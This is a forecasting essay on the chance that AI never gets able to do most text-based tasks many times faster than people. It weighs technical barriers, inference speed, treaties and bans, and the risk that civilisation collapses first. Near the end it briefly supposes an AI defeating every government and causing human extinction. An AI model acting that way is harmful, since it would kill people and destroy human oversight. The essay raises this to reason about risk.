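Some of the best-known critics of today's AI don't believe in a lasting barrier. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a different design, which would learn how the world behaves and plan its actions by predicting their results. He thinks many of his colleagues have chosen the wrong method and that another could work.

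*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) gives more detailed reasons why the method may stall. DeepMind's AI AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top league of the computer game StarCraft II. A professional needs at most 23 years, on a deliberately generous estimate, so people learn the game over 2,500 times as fast. Developers can't always make up the difference with more data, because for some skills there is hardly any. For example, few recordings of psychotherapy exist, and the most important business negotiations take place in private. More computing power may not help enough either. Bouchard cites a calculation by Toby Ord that increasing one kind of training by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

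These are serious objections to forecasts of AGI within a few years, and Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. The essay's claim that language models have never produced a correct new idea in any academic field is already out of date. The point about data still matters for text-based work, since negotiation and some kinds of advice leave few public records. It matters less for mathematics and programming, where AI can generate its own practice problems and check the answers.

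None of this supports "never", and Bouchard doesn't claim that it does. Bouchard accepts that AGI could take much longer than a hundred years, but says that everything will be solved eventually, "barring catastrophe". Bouchard thinks people would surely obtain the necessary knowledge if science continued for another thousand years.

The methods used in AI have changed before. Erdil describes how economists in the 2010s came to think of AI as a machine for making predictions, because the systems of the time did that well. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. People who had correctly listed the limits of those systems would have been badly wrong to expect the same limits in 2025.

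*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* notes that the AI researchers Terry Winograd and Eric Horvitz compared their field to alchemy, four decades apart. Alchemy illustrates the difference between a stalled method and a lasting barrier. The alchemists could not have made gold with any recipe they tried, because they were using chemistry, but physicists later made tiny amounts of it from other elements in particle accelerators.

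That leaves the possibility of a barrier that nobody has described. If we replace the 20% in the earlier example of ten difficulty levels with Davidson's intuitive 10% chance that AGI is impossible, the chance of a barrier after AI has passed seven levels is 3/93, or about 3%. This is only a rough guide, because the number of levels is invented. But AGI as Davidson defines it must do virtually any cognitive task, while the threshold requires only most text-based ones, so a barrier below the threshold is less likely. A reasonable estimate is about 2%, and anything from 0.5% to 5% would be defensible.

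### What limits the speed of a language model?

AI might also be able to do the work but never do it fast. A language model has to generate its tokens one at a time, and for each token the chips have to read from memory all the weights (the numbers learned in training) that the model uses.

Suppose a model uses 200 billion weights for each token, and each weight takes up one byte. A leading AI chip of 2025 could read about 8 trillion bytes per second, so one such chip would need

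200 billion / 8 trillion = 0.025 seconds

per token, which allows 40 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help, because the chip would just spend more of its time waiting for memory.

Eight chips could each hold an eighth of the weights and read them at the same time, which would cut the reading time to about 3.1 milliseconds. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer. If the model has 100 layers, with two exchanges per layer at 5 microseconds each, the exchanges add one millisecond per token. The model then writes about 240 tokens per second. With 64 chips it writes about 720, three times as fast with eight times the hardware. Even with unlimited chips, it could not exceed 1,000 tokens per second unless the exchanges became faster.

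Faster answers therefore cost more. Providers keep prices down by serving many users at once, so that each time the chips read the model's weights, they produce a token for every user. Serving fewer users makes each answer faster, because the chips have fewer conversations to read, but fewer people then share the cost.

Engineers have several ways around these limits. A small model can predict the next few tokens and the large model can check them all in one pass, which saves time when the predictions are right. Some chips store the model's weights on the chip itself, where they can be read much faster. In 2025 Cerebras, which makes very large chips of this type, advertised about 3,000 tokens per second for a mid-sized OpenAI model. That is roughly the rate needed to produce the earlier two-hour memo at 1,000 times human speed, though the best models are usually larger and slower.

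### What physics allows

Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, and nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second. Signals in an optical fibre travel more than a million times as fast. As Erdil's earlier work on clock speeds showed, we can't infer how fast a machine thinks from hardware ratios like these, but they are more useful for judging whether physics rules out a fast machine.

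If a neuron fires 200 times a second, each step of the brain's work takes about 5 milliseconds. A machine that did the same work faster would have less time for each step, so signals could not travel as far in one step. It would also need more power. The table uses the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain and assumes that a chip needs one kilowatt to do that many, which is roughly what the leading AI chips need.

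| Speed compared with a brain | Time per step | Distance a signal can travel in a fibre | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.5 milliseconds | 100 kilometres | 10 kilowatts |
| 1,000 times | 5 microseconds | 1 kilometre | 1 megawatt |
| 1,000,000 times | 5 nanoseconds | 1 metre | 1 gigawatt |

At 1,000 times human speed, the machine could fill a large building and would use less power than many data centres. At a million times, it would have to use a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, in a space about a metre across, and nothing could keep it cool. More efficient chips would help. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The chips in the table use 10⁻¹² joules per operation, so even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, they would use over 100,000 times the minimum.

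These figures assume that a machine could divide its work among many parts as well as a brain does, and engineers might never manage that. But neither the speed of light nor the minimum energy prevents AI from working 10 or even 1,000 times as fast as people.

### Capable but slow

Speed alone would keep AI below the threshold only if AI learned to do most text-based tasks acceptably but always took more than a tenth as long as people. An AI generating 100 tokens per second could use 72,000 tokens on a memo that takes a person two hours, or 1.4 million on a forty-hour project, and still be ten times faster. An AI that needed more tokens could still be fast enough if its work consisted of separate attempts, because many copies could make them at once. It would be too slow only if the work required a very long chain of reasoning in which every step depended on the last.

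The first systems that can do most of the work may well be slow as well as expensive if developers make up for poor algorithms with more computing, as Erdil expects. But it would be strange if they stayed slow forever. Chess programs soon stopped needing a supercomputer, and once a working system exists, engineers can train a smaller, faster model on its output, build chips that suit it, and cut unnecessary steps from its reasoning.

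If "many times faster" means ten times human speed, this possibility adds perhaps 0.2 percentage points to the chance of "never", because AI that does acceptable work on short tasks usually exceeds that speed already.

If AI had to be 1,000 times faster than people, it would have to finish a forty-hour project in less than two and a half minutes. Even at 3,000 tokens per second, a model could generate about 430,000 tokens in that time. For a question that a person answers in ten seconds, it could generate only 30, too few to write out much reasoning. Higher speeds are physically possible, but reaching them with the most capable models would take large improvements in hardware, and people might lose interest in further speed long before then. Under this stricter requirement, the possibility that AI is capable but too slow could add around five percentage points to the probability of "never",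 more than all the arguments that machines can't do the work.

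## Could people decide never to build it?

Even if no barrier keeps AI below the threshold, people could choose never to build AI that reaches it. They would have to make that choice before such AI existed, and it would have to bind every country and every later generation.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives a general reason to doubt that such a choice could last. His technological completion conjecture states that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Research funding can affect which capabilities come first, but on this view people eventually obtain them all.

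His reason is that neglected technologies get easier to develop. As instruments and general understanding improve, people may find an indirect route to the capability, or the direct route may come to need very little effort. AI is already getting easier to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third each year. If a model takes 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, a single chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 32 years to train it. After ten years of improvement at that rate, the same chip could train an equally capable model in less than five hours.

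The meaning of "effectively cease" is unclear. Banning AI research alone would not be enough, because doctors would still study brains and engineers would still want faster chips for other purposes. If the conjecture is right, discoveries in those fields would eventually make AI easy to build. A permanent ban on AI would therefore have to stop a large part of science or be an exception to the conjecture.

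Bostrom accepts that there could be exceptions. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though the rest of science continued. Anyone who expects the second outcome has to explain how enough people would come to oppose developing it, how their decision would stop every country and underground group, and how it would last for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that the explanation can't depend on something that would itself transform human life, such as worldwide mind control.

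### Restraint in the past

Technologies are less inevitable than people often assume. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, nuclear energy and the genetic modification of people. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. Countries have also held back without an explicit agreement. They have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive.

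Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many still need much more analysis. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), describes some of them. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because we forget the weapons that governments planned but never built.

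That seems right, but most of these cases tell us little about permanent restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated in detail. One is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which the group values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The others are nuclear power in some countries and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. People have given up a great deal in all three cases, but none of the restraint began before 1964.

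The longest deliberate ban Maas describes, on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, lasted 250 years. It covered one country, while others went on improving their guns. Unplanned delays have lasted much longer. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733. This delay fits the conjecture, since the invention came eventually.

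AI research has also had setbacks. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas also suggests that early investment in hardware suited to other methods may have delayed neural networks by decades. Researchers returned to neural networks anyway, and today's language models are built from them.

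To keep AI below the threshold, everyone has to refrain from crossing it. The history of nuclear weapons is encouraging if the aim is to limit how many countries have them, but several countries still built them. If thirty countries could each build AI that reached the threshold, and each independently had a 95% chance of refraining for good, the chance that all thirty refrained would be only 21%. Individuals can break a norm too. A scientist in China edited the genes of human babies. His prison sentence may have discouraged others, but it came after he had shown that it could be done.

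AI also lacks some features that made restraint easier in the past. According to Maas, a technology is easier to give up if it takes many steps to develop and earns nothing along the way, if a single institution controls it, or if the public dislikes it. AI companies can sell each improved model, and many companies and countries are working on AI. Public dislike could still grow, but it would have to overcome much stronger commercial interests than opposition to human cloning did.

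### A ban on use would not be enough

Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. If a government built an AI that could do most text-based tasks at fifty times human speed, tested it and then locked it away forever, AI would still have reached the threshold. Many historical bans covered only use. Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations, for example, but people still know how to build them. To keep AI below the threshold, a ban has to cover development, including secret military projects.

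A ban on development might also cover the wrong systems. Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. AI could reach the threshold while far less capable than that. Their proposal would still make the threshold harder to reach by stopping progress before AI can automate AI research. But it encourages specialised systems for work such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Several systems can share the work, so if specialised systems together learned to do most text-based tasks quickly, AI could reach the threshold without anyone breaking the agreement.

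### What current proposals ask for

The proposal by Scher and colleagues is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would prohibit training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, required. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and chips, because otherwise people might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on ordinary home computers.

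Even this treaty is meant to end once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, experts agreed on how to make superintelligence safe, and there were strong controls on misuse. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the purpose as "breathing room", partly for research into how to design superhuman minds safely. Members would review the treaty every three years and could leave with 12 months' notice.

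Other proposals are similar or more modest. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Semafor reports that in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project asks the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Dario Amodei has asked for only "an extra year or two". AI companies' own pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, or were meant to end once the companies had better safeguards.

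A few people want indefinite limits on the computation used to train a neural network and on how fast it runs. The limit on speed could keep AI below the threshold even if AI learned to do the work. But permanent limits have much less support than a pause. Maas notes that even thinkers who worry most about the distant future generally want advanced AI eventually, because it could make people richer and help them survive other dangers. Giving it up for good makes sense mainly to those who think it has almost no chance of being made safe.

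A temporary ban could become permanent by accident if its conditions for ending were never met, for instance because experts never agreed that superintelligence was safe. But governments would then face growing pressure to relax the conditions. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may at some point have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

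### How long is permanent?

A ban can be very reliable from year to year and still be unlikely to last. If it has the same chance f of failing each year, the chance that it lasts t years is

P(lasts t years) = (1 − f)^t.

| Chance of failing each year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 0.4% | 67% | 1.8% | almost zero |
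| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

The second row describes a ban that lasts 250 years on average, as long as the Tokugawa ban on firearms. Such a ban would have less than a 2% chance of reaching 1,000 years. The 250-year average is generous, because the Tokugawa ban is the longest deliberate one among Maas's examples. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, a ban would need a failure rate of about 0.007% a year, or one failure in roughly 14,000 years. People have been farming for only about 10,000 years, and no government has lasted nearly that long.

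A ban could last 10,000 years and still fail later. It has a chance of lasting forever only if its hazard rate, the yearly risk that a ban still in force will fail, keeps falling fast enough.

The failure rate that matters is the chance per year that AI reaches the threshold, which isn't the same as the chance that a treaty ends. If a treaty collapsed but governments agreed on a new one two years later, AI might still be below the threshold. A secret project could also reach the threshold while the treaty was still in force. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

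### Could a ban become stable?

A ban would be most likely to last if it followed a frightening accident. MIRI says a crisis or near miss could suddenly make governments willing to act. For example, an AI system might cause a disaster that killed millions of people, and every major government might then agree to stop AI development.

Governments could enforce a ban fairly easily at first. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. That would give other countries time to intervene. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their proposed treaty would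 restrict. If those people stopped working on AI and trained no successors, much of their practical knowledge might disappear within two generations.

In time, the ban might need less enforcement. Grace observes that many people think Victorian clothes look better than modern ones, but hardly anyone wears them in the street because it would seem strange. Building AI could come to seem strange or shameful in the same way. A stable world government could also watch for anyone who tried to build it. Bostrom thinks a society could stop changing altogether if a very stable political system used greatly improved surveillance to preserve itself.

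A ban could plausibly last a century or two this way, but most of the protections would weaken later. Chip production is concentrated today because it is so difficult, and progress in other fields could make it easier. Memories of the accident would fade, and people born long afterwards might doubt the official account. A taboo against AI could also disappear as easily as Victorian fashions in clothing did.

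A world government would be the best protection against these changes, but it would itself have to stay the same for thousands of years. Governments usually change because leaders die, their successors want different things, and officials reinterpret the rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could keep an institution faithful to its original aims for millions of years or more. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work. Rulers would write a constitution, build an AGI that understood it and aimed to enforce it, and give the AGI the power to do so.

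But an AI that could interpret a constitution, investigate violations and run a government would almost certainly be able to do most text-based work. If it also worked many times faster than people, the rulers using it to enforce the ban would already have built what the ban prohibits. This is a special case of Bostrom's requirement that the explanation for permanent restraint must not itself bring about the transformation people are trying to prevent.

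The argument doesn't completely rule out a permanent ban. Existing AI can help officials search messages and financial records, and that might be enough for a government to detect secret projects. Medicine could also make rulers live much longer. Bostrom calculates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. But surveillance can't stop rulers from changing their minds, and even rulers who lived for a thousand years would eventually die or lose power.

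### How likely is a permanent decision?

A rough estimate requires two judgements. The first is the chance that an effective worldwide ban on development takes hold before AI reaches the threshold. AI already does acceptable work on more than half of short text-based tasks, so there may be little time left for a ban, and the most prominent proposals have not yet led to a binding one. But a serious accident could quickly lead to one, and if AI improves slowly at long projects, there could be decades to negotiate. A probability of about 15% seems reasonable.

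The other factor is the chance that such a ban would never fail. Its failure rate would have to keep falling for thousands of years, without help from AI that had reached the threshold. A chance of 3% is probably generous, but it allows for forms of government that nobody has thought of. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.45%. Someone who expected an early ban and very stable institutions might put the result as high as 3%, while someone who expected AI to reach the threshold within a few years might put it below 0.1%.

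## How much depends on civilisation surviving?

Civilisation could end before AI reaches the threshold, even if no barrier stands in the way and people never give up on building it. The chance of this depends on the risk in each year and on how many years AI still needs.

### An early model of AI and disaster

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application that included both AI and disaster in one calculation. Researchers at the organisation now called MIRI designed it to turn a user's beliefs into a forecast of human-level AI up to 2070. They thought that futurists relied too much on single stories, and that even experts were too confident in stories that are easy to picture. So they had users give probabilities for several smaller questions, and the program calculated what the answers implied.

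The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* groups the questions into four parts:

1. Is human-level AI possible in principle?
2. If so, how long would it take if nothing unusual happened?
3. What if a nuclear war or another catastrophe interrupted research?
4. What if people found ways to boost researchers' brains?

Users answered the first question with a single probability that applied to every year. *A5 Math*, which explains part of the calculation, compares this to gods rolling dice before history starts, so that AI is either possible or impossible for all time. The answer therefore serves the same purpose as an estimate of the chance of a lasting barrier. For AI that copies the brain, the program multiplied this probability by the chance that computers would be powerful enough by a given year and the chance that neuroscience would be advanced enough by then. If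 those three figures were 90%, 80% and 50%, the chance of brain-like AI by that year would be 36%.

For all other kinds of AI, users directly chose a curve of likely dates. *A6 Math* describes how the program combined the two forecasts, treating them as independent. If brain-like AI had a 36% chance of arriving by 2070 and other AI had 34%, the chance of at least one arriving would be 0.36 + 0.34 − 0.36 × 0.34, or about 58%. The answer to the first question seems to have had no effect on the forecast for other kinds of AI. A user who was sure that AI was impossible could still get a forecast in which it arrived, so the model is a poor tool for estimating "never".

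Answering the fourth question moved the dates earlier. In an example from *A9 Math*, AI that would have arrived in 2060 arrives in 2050 because enhanced scientists have done ten extra years' worth of research by then. *A9 Math* includes selecting embryos for research ability among the possible enhancements. AI that helps with AI research would have the same effect.

For disasters, users gave a yearly rate of nuclear war and another for everything else, and either rate could change between 2010 and 2070. *A8 Math* specifies a nuclear war big enough to seriously set back science worldwide. The program then calculated the chance that either AI or a disaster had happened by each year. With a 58% chance of AI by 2070 and a 20% chance of disaster, the rule in *A10 Math* gives

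0.58 + 0.20 − 0.58 × 0.20 = 0.664.

So there is a 66.4% chance of at least one of the two. The 11.6% subtracted is the chance that both happen by 2070, and the rule doesn't account for which comes first. The order matters for "never", because a war in 2060 can't prevent AI that arrived in 2040.

The program also stopped at disasters that only delayed research, whereas "never" requires a permanent end.

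### Which comes first?

Let *a* be the chance per year that AI reaches the threshold, and *c* the chance per year of a permanent end, each given that neither has happened yet. (In the earlier three-factor formula, these letters stood for overall chances.) Suppose *a* stays constant at 2% and *c* at 0.1%.

Out of 10,000 possible worlds in which civilisation survives and AI has not yet reached the threshold, AI reaches it in about 200 during the next year and civilisation ends in about 10. Civilisation therefore ends first in 10 of the 210 worlds where either event happens, or 4.8%. Fewer worlds remain each year, but the two events occur in the same proportion, so the overall chance that civilisation ends first is also 4.8%.

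Calculus gives the same result. The chance that neither event has happened after t years is e^(−(a+c)t). The chance that the end comes during a very short time dt after that is c × e^(−(a+c)t) × dt. Adding this up over all future times gives

P(end comes first) = ∫₀^∞ c e^(−(a+c)t) dt = c/(a + c).

If *a* is only 0.2%, the chance rises to 0.1/0.3, or 33%. Dividing *a* by ten makes "never" about seven times as likely by this route, because civilisation has to survive much longer to reach the threshold.

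The chance of recovery affects the result just as much. If civilisation has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, but people recover from 90% of collapses, then only a tenth of collapses are permanent and *c* falls to 0.01%.

| Chance per year of reaching the threshold | Years until an even chance, if civilisation lasts | End comes first, no recovery (c = 0.1%) | End comes first, 90% recovery (c = 0.01%) |
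|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.2% | 347 | 33% | 4.8% |

The answer depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so it would stay the same if rapid technological progress doubled both the chance of success and the chance of disaster.

Both values of *a* are close to existing forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave AGI an even chance by roughly the late 2050s, which corresponds to a little over 2% a year. Davidson's calendar-year model, which leaves out everything researchers have learned about AI, gives a chance of about 0.3% a year. AI's progress since then is a good reason to prefer a figure of 2% or higher, but a long stall is possible.

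### What constant rates leave out

Real dangers change over time. New weapons could make each century more dangerous than the last, or better institutions could make it safer. With *a* at 0.2%, if *c* were 0.1% for 100 years and zero afterwards, the chance that civilisation ends before such AI is built would fall from 33% to 8.6%. But if the danger never falls close to zero, a civilisation that needs ten thousand years to build such AI will probably not survive long enough to build it.

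Nobody knows the true rates either, and replacing an uncertain rate with its average can badly understate the risk. If *a* is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, the chance that the end comes first is the average of 4.8% and 33%, or 19%. Using the average value of *a*, 1.1%, gives only 8.3%. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that progress is slow, so a forecast that ignores this possibility because it seems unlikely will be too low.

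The Uncertain Future allowed for this kind of doubt in its estimates of disaster. Each simulated world had a fixed "disaster-proneness", so a world unusually prone to nuclear war in 2010 would still be unusually prone in 2070.

A constant *a* is also a poor model of a temporary obstacle to AI. If a treaty keeps AI below the threshold for 200 years, *a* is zero throughout that time while the danger continues. The chance that civilisation ends for good in that period is 2% if *c* is 0.01%, and 18% if *c* is 0.1%. The added risk is smaller if the treaty also makes the world safer.

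### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

A catastrophe kills a large share of humanity. A collapse destroys the industry and institutions that make advanced research possible, perhaps for centuries. Extinction kills everyone. Only extinction and a collapse without recovery count as a permanent end of civilisation. The easiest mistake in estimating *c* is to treat every great disaster as such an end.

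Catastrophes have rarely come close to causing human extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, yet the survivors' descendants live there today. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 1% to 5% of the world's population without causing a collapse. To cause extinction, a disaster has to reach people in nearly every environment on Earth and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

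### How dangerous is nature?

Natural causes alone are very unlikely to end civilisation before AI reaches the threshold. A typical mammal species lasts a few million years, which implies an extinction risk of around one in a million per year (Sandberg, 2014).

The human record supports a similar figure. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the survival of the genus Homo to put the yearly risk below one in 870,000. If the genus is about two million years old, a constant risk of one in 870,000 would have given it only about a 10% chance of lasting this long. A much higher risk would have made its survival very unlikely.

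People can only look back on a history in which their ancestors survived, however dangerous it was, and this weakens the argument from past survival. But evidence that doesn't depend on human survival also suggests that the largest natural disasters are rare. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that huge lava floods, which probably contributed to three of the five great mass extinctions, occur once every 20 to 30 million years. The chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth in the coming century is about one in 120,000, and people would probably survive most such impacts.

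The researcher Seth Baum points out a more important limit, which is that early humans didn't have modern civilisation's fragile systems, such as power grids and chip factories. An eruption that killed many but not all of them might today also destroy global trade and stop research. The survival record is therefore good evidence about extinction but little evidence about collapse.

### How dangerous are people?

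In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction separately. Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the superforecasters' median answers with Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020).

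| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Other natural disasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The totals include causes that the table doesn't list, and the superforecasters estimated their total separately. Ord's "existential catastrophe" covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and permanent collapse but also, for example, a permanent dictatorship that could still have advanced computers. His figures are therefore somewhat too high as estimates of the chance of civilisation ending permanently.

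The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was over 50 times as likely as extinction by nuclear war. The main way a war could kill most of humanity is through nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail for years. One group of scientists estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people this way. Another group expects far less smoke and a milder effect. Even under the worse estimate, around three billion people would survive, more than the world's population in 1950. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would make it much harder to deal with other threats.

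For engineered diseases, Ord's estimate is 330 times the superforecasters'. Both are mostly judgement, because there is no record from which to calculate such risks. A natural pandemic would have to infect nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it infected, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how that could happen. But people could design an agent that spreads without symptoms for a long time before it kills. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to research on mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life. They warned that the immune systems of humans, animals and plants might fail to recognise them.

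Ord and MacAskill think climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. Other researchers argue that nobody has studied the worst cases enough, and that warming could make war or famine more likely.

### From a century's risk to a yearly rate

If the chance of an event within T years is p, and the danger is constant, the yearly rate is −ln(1 − p)/T. The table applies this to several of the estimates. For extinction and existential catastrophe, it leaves out the risk from AI, because an AI able to destroy humanity would probably have reached the threshold already.

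| Basis for the estimate | Yearly rate | End comes first if a = 2% | End comes first if a = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, upper limit | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| Superforecasters, extinction without AI | 0.008% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe without AI | 0.08% | 3.7% | 28% |
| Superforecasters, any catastrophe | 0.12% | 5.7% | 38% |

The last row assumes that every catastrophe is permanent, which is clearly wrong, so a *c* of 0.1% is a high estimate. The superforecasters' figures imply roughly that rate for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, and most such disasters wouldn't even cause a lasting collapse.

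Extinction figures also leave out permanent collapse. Suppose one catastrophe in ten causes a collapse, and people never recover from one collapse in ten. Permanent collapse would then add about 0.001 percentage points to the yearly rate. It would match the superforecasters' risk of extinction without AI only if people recovered much less often or catastrophes caused collapse much more often.

It is hard to say whose estimates deserve more trust. Superforecasters have good records on questions about the next few years, but Hadshar notes that there is little evidence about their accuracy on technical subjects or over many decades. The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers also tended to give lower risks. That might mean they were better judges, or only that they knew how other forecasters think. AI experts can also disagree widely. In a survey that the blogger titotal describes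 in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, their estimates of the probability of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

A *c* of around 0.02% a year seems reasonable before considering AI's own effects. This is more than twice the superforecasters' rate of extinction without AI. I set it higher to allow for permanent collapse and for the possibility that Ord is closer to the truth about engineered diseases.

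### Would people recover?

After a collapse, survivors would have large advantages over the people who first industrialised. They would know that electricity and vaccines were possible, and some would know how to produce them. They would also have books, improved crops and enormous amounts of refined metal above ground. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that recovery is likely. He points to Hiroshima, whose population returned to its earlier level within about a decade of the atomic bomb. That example shows how hard people will work to rebuild, but Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, and after a global collapse there would be no comparable outside help.

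The researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined how survivors might rebuild industry and found several plausible paths. But she follows them only to about the level of England in the early nineteenth century, and assumes that survivors can still dig coal from a giant surface mine in the United States. She now thinks her conclusion was too optimistic.

The most serious doubt is whether survivors would have enough fuel to recover. People have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, and extracting the rest often requires machines that survivors wouldn't have. Without cheap fuel, it might be difficult to make enough steel, cement and fertiliser for an industrial economy. MacAskill worries that burning more coal now would make a later recovery harder.

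But the collapse would be permanent only if rebuilding industry were impossible, not just slow. Survivors could burn charcoal, build dams and windmills, and melt down old steel instead of smelting ore. Even if this took ten times as long as the first industrial revolution, the delay would be only a few thousand years. At a natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 per year, a humanity without industry would have about a 99% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. The record of early humans is better evidence about these survivors than about us, because the survivors would also lack modern technology.

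In March 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 69% chance that, if the world's population fell below 400 million before 2100, it would exceed a billion again by the year 3000. This implies at most a 31% chance that the population would never recover, since recovery could also come after 3000. A large population doesn't guarantee advanced research, though, as the world had about a billion people in 1800 and very little industry.

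A roughly 90% chance of recovery therefore seems reasonable, and perhaps a little low if people have tens of thousands of years to try.

### What if civilisation collapses more than once?

Using the same 90% for every collapse assumes that the second recovery is as easy as the first. It might be harder, because each industrial civilisation uses up some of the fuel and ore that is easiest to reach. Rodriguez's coal mine, for example, could supply only one recovery.

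Suppose people recover from the first collapse 90% of the time but never from a second. With *a* at 2% and collapses at 0.1% a year, a first collapse comes before the threshold 4.8% of the time. The chance of a permanent end before the threshold is then

0.048 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.048) ≈ 0.7%,

compared with 0.5% if every recovery is equally likely. With *a* at 0.2%, the same change raises the chance from 4.8% to 13%. Doubts about repeated recovery therefore matter mostly to people who expect AI to take centuries.

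A rebuilt civilisation would also go through its own dangerous period. People have had nuclear weapons since 1945, and 81 years later AI has still not reached the threshold. If a second civilisation also took 81 years to get from nuclear weapons to today's level of AI, and faced a 0.1% chance of collapse each year, it would have about an 8% chance of collapsing before it got there. But it might find records of neural networks and skip several decades of failed methods.

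### When AI itself is the danger

Expecting AI to cause human extinction is usually not a strong reason to believe in "never". To defeat every government on Earth, an AI would have to plan, program, persuade and do research, and do most of this faster than its opponents. Such an AI would already have reached the threshold, so "never" would be false even if it then killed everyone.

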